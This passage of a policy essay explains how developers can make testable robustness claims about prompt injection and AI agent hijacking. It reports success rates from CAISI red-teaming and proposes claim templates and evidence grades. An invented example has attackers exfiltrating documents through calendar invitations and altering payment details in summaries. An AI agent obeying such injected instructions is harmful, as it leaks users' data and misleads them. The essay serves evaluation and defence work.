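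The curves are easy to challenge. A second red team could do so by fulfilling the same requests in a tenth of the time. The developer's main claim, that the expected large-scale harm stays below some threshold, is much harder to refute, because expected harm could be low despite one disaster or high despite several years without one.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, recommends testing with adaptive attacks, repeating attempts and reporting results separately for each of the attacker's goals. When CAISI tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A red team then developed new attacks on some of the user tasks and tried them on tasks it had held back,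 where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. Using held-back tasks ensured that the attack worked beyond the examples used to develop it.

NIST has not finished its standards for AI agents. In January, CAISI (2026) was still asking the public for ways to measure agents' security. In May, Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that NIST planned to draft guidance on agents by early autumn and finalise it by 2027. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft from November, defines terms for attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge that later standards can use. NIST (2026) is accepting comments on the draft until 18 December.

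Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as Owotogbe and colleagues summarise it, legally requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level. Providers that fail to comply may face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But no test can show that a system falls short until somebody specifies what level is appropriate. Developers can also look to METR's *safety security framework*, a sample company policy that links to the EU's code of practice for AI and has headings for safety margins, reassessment after material changes and independent external assessors.

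### Agreements, conflicts and a gap

Nearly all this advice calls for developers to specify the system and the attacker. Most of it also calls for more than one kind of test, and the official guidance and the audit study recommend retesting when something changes. The disagreements are about the tests themselves.

UK AISI accepts results on existing datasets as one type of evidence, while Carlini and colleagues consider attacks that weren't adapted to the defence to be of very limited use. Both positions make sense if developers report such results as weak evidence and don't draw broad conclusions from them.

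Owotogbe and colleagues want common measures and comparable tools so that people can compare audits. Yet the history of broken defences suggests that a good attack has to be tailored to the defence. Some of the practitioners they surveyed saw this problem and asked for a balance between standardisation and flexibility. A sensible compromise would be to standardise the wording of claims and the reporting of results, and leave attackers free to choose their methods.

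Researchers also disagree about how much effort to assume from the attacker. Carlini and colleagues assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker, and Nasr and colleagues allow a great deal of computing power, whereas UK AISI measures how long evasion takes. A claim that states the attacker's budget can accommodate both approaches, because a developer can state the budget as "unlimited".

None of the researchers' lists, the 44 audit requirements or UK AISI's five steps includes announcing in advance which result would make the developer withdraw its claim. Owotogbe and colleagues' acceptance criteria come closest, but they determine whether a system passes an audit and don't commit the developer to anything if an outsider breaks the system a month later.

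### Seven things to state in the claim

A developer can close this gap by including seven things in the claim. Each one removes an excuse the developer might otherwise use after a successful attack.

| Item | What to state | Excuse it removes |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The model, filters, tools and settings, including parts from other suppliers | "You tested the wrong configuration" |
| Attacker | Goals, access and knowledge of the defence | "Real criminals wouldn't know the design" |
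| Budget | Hours, queries and attempts per goal | "They spent too long on it" |
| Success criterion | The event that counts, and who or what decides whether it happened | "That was only a summarising error" |
| Form | "Never", or a rate over a named set of goals | "'Resists' doesn't mean 'always prevents'" |
| Period of validity | An end date, and any changes that end the claim sooner | "That was true when we wrote it" |
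| Refuting observation | The result that would make the developer withdraw the claim | "One bad result proves nothing" |

Developers should be careful about claiming that an attack can never succeed. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, so a claim that any one of them could never be hijacked would have been false. But some models were hijacked far more often than others, and claims about attack success rates could have captured that difference.

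An attack success rate should cover goals of similar seriousness. In CAISI's earlier tests, five injected tasks had an average success rate of 57%, which rose to 80% when the testers made 25 attempts at each. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to downloading and running a malicious program. A developer could lower the average by blocking only the harmless emails, but its customers would be hardly any safer.

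The period of validity is easy to abuse. A company that updates its product every week could let each claim expire before anybody had time to test it. To prevent this, the company should keep every version available to testers for a fixed time, even after customers have moved to a newer one.

### Four grades of evidence

A precise claim can still have almost no evidence behind it, so the developer should also say what kind of test the system has survived.

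| Grade | Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A static attack set | The system withstands these particular attacks |
| 2 | Adaptive attacks by the developer | The system withstands the attacks its own designers could devise within the budget |
| 3 | Adaptive attacks by independent people with full knowledge of the defence | The system withstands attackers of similar skill within the budget |
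| 4 | A guarantee under stated assumptions | No attack in a defined class works while the assumptions hold |

A developer who can test only against a static set of attacks should include ones that have worked on robust models. In the contest that CAISI described, attacks that had worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A set of attacks that had worked only on weak models would therefore be a poor test of a strong one.

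The grade describes the kind of test, not how well it was carried out. An outside team that spends an afternoon attacking the email assistant produces grade 3 evidence, but a month of attacks by the assistant's own engineers may be stronger evidence. So the report should give the hours and queries spent and show that the attacks work when the defence is switched off. It should also give the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completes with the defence set as it was in the test.

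A guarantee is the strongest evidence, but only for the claim it covers. Carlini and colleagues point out that proofs about image classifiers generally cover only a specific set of images. A developer who certifies 10,000 test photographs hasn't certified the ones customers will upload, though a method such as randomised smoothing can certify each new photograph as it arrives. The assumptions behind a guarantee also need testing, preferably by the independent attackers who would produce grade 3 evidence.

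### The email assistant's claim, rewritten

Suppose the email assistant relies on a filter and can send mail to any address. Its maker might replace "resists prompt injection" with the following claim, in which all details and figures are invented for illustration.

| Item | The maker's claim (invented) |
|---|---|
| System version | Version 4.2 with default settings and access to mail, calendar and attachments |
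| Attacker | A team that can email the user, knows the filter's design and code, and has a copy to practise on, but cannot log in to the user's account |
| Budget | 200 hours of work and 50,000 practice queries, then up to 50 emails per document |
| Success criterion | The mail server's log shows that the assistant sent the document, or any paragraph of it, to an address the user had not approved |
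| Form | The team obtains fewer than 5% of documents, tested on 200 chosen at random |
| Period of validity | Until 30 June 2027, or until the maker changes the model, the filter or the tools |
| Refuting observation | One team that keeps to these limits obtains 20 or more of the 200 documents |

To allow for luck, the maker treats the claim as refuted only if a team obtains at least 20 documents, or 10%. If the true rate were 5%, a team would obtain 10 documents on average, and 20 or more in only about 0.3% of tests, assuming that the results for different documents are independent. If 20 teams took the test, the chance that at least one would obtain 20 or more by luck would be about 5%.

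Suppose a team spends 180 hours on the assistant, finds that the filter handles calendar invitations badly, and obtains 31 documents. This refutes the claim. The maker can't object that the team knew the filter's design, because the claim covered attackers with that knowledge. The maker can repair the filter and make a new claim about version 4.3, but the claim about version 4.2 is still false.

If the team had obtained 12 documents, the result would not have refuted the claim. The measured rate of 6% would have been above the 5% limit, but a true rate of 5% would produce 12 or more successes in about 30% of tests. The maker couldn't cite the result as support either, since a true rate of 7% or 8% could easily have produced it. A test with more documents would help distinguish between these rates.

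If the maker later added a program that blocks all mail to unapproved addresses, it could change "fewer than 5%" to "never", and one leaked document would then refute the claim.

### Cost

At $100 an hour, the 200 hours in the invented claim would cost $20,000 for each team. A company that released a new version every month and hired one team each time would spend $240,000 a year. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a review of responses to CAISI's request for information, points out that such costs burden smaller firms more. It adds that a standard based on one architecture favours companies whose products already use that architecture.

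The second problem is avoidable. The invented claim specifies what must not happen to a document, and the maker can prevent it in any way it likes. The first problem is harder to solve, but most of the cost is in testing. Writing a precise claim takes an afternoon, and a small company can honestly say that it has only grade 1 evidence. It can also spend its money where a failure would matter most. One practitioner in Owotogbe and colleagues' survey warned against "over-burdening low risk systems", and an assistant that only sorts newsletters probably doesn't need testing by a specialist team every month.

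Larger companies could still advertise better evidence, sometimes for products that are no more secure. Shared tools would narrow this gap in evidence a little. CAISI, for instance, has published its improvements to the AgentDojo tests for anyone to use.

### Secrecy

Developers may not want to reveal how their defences work. Testers may not want to publish their attacks, because criminals could copy them and developers could train their systems on them, making the next test too easy. The British trade association techUK (2024) wrote that the UK institute would publish only selected results and keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation.

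A robustness claim can be testable even if most of the sensitive details stay secret. The developer can show its design to independent attackers under a confidentiality agreement, and the attackers can withhold their successful inputs while publishing how many hours they spent, how many queries they made and how many goals they achieved. UK AISI similarly proposes that developers share a version of their safeguards justification with outside reviewers and perhaps a redacted one with the public.

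Customers then have to trust the people who saw the unredacted version. They also can't run the test themselves, so the result should count for less than one that outsiders can check. If the developer refuses to show its design even to the testers, the attackers lack the full knowledge that grade 3 requires.

### Conflicts of interest

A testing firm that hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to stop searching for weaknesses early. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose who selected and funded them and whether they helped to build the system. Even with disclosure, a developer could still hire five teams and publish only the result it likes best. To help prevent this, the developer could announce each test before it begins and publish every result, including those from teams it doesn't hire again.

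Attackers can be biased in the other direction. A team that wants publicity, or is paid for each success, may stretch the definition of an attack. Agreeing beforehand on what counts as a successful attack and what result would refute the claim restrains both sides, because neither can reinterpret the result afterwards. This can't make a lazy team search harder, but planting weaknesses for the team to find would expose its lack of effort.

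UK AISI allows third parties either to collect the evidence themselves or to assess evidence the developer has collected. Third-party collection gives better protection, since an assessor may never learn about an attack the developer left out.

### Claims too narrow to matter

A developer can make a claim easy to test and defend by making it about something unimportant. Chouldechova and colleagues give the absurd example of defining a harmful response as one containing the word "hibiscus". The invented claim about the email assistant has the same fault to a lesser degree, because it covers only documents sent to strangers. It would still be true if an attacker put a false change of bank details into every morning summary, which could cost the customer far more than a leaked contract.

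Broadening the claim to "the assistant is safe to use" would make it untestable again. The maker could instead state a precise claim for each kind of harm its customers care about, and list what those claims leave out. For false summaries, it might claim that attackers can alter a payment detail in fewer than 2% of summaries, or admit that it has no evidence. Customers should help choose the harms, because the maker will be tempted to pick the ones its product handles well.

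It isn't clear how well customers would understand a long list of exclusions. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) reviewed nine sources on robustness testing and found no studies of how practitioners interpret robustness reports. That is a very small sample, but this should be studied before anyone relies on such lists to inform customers. Meanwhile, the maker should take "resists prompt injection" off its product page, because many readers would assume the phrase covers false summaries, and a test for leaked documents can't support that claim.
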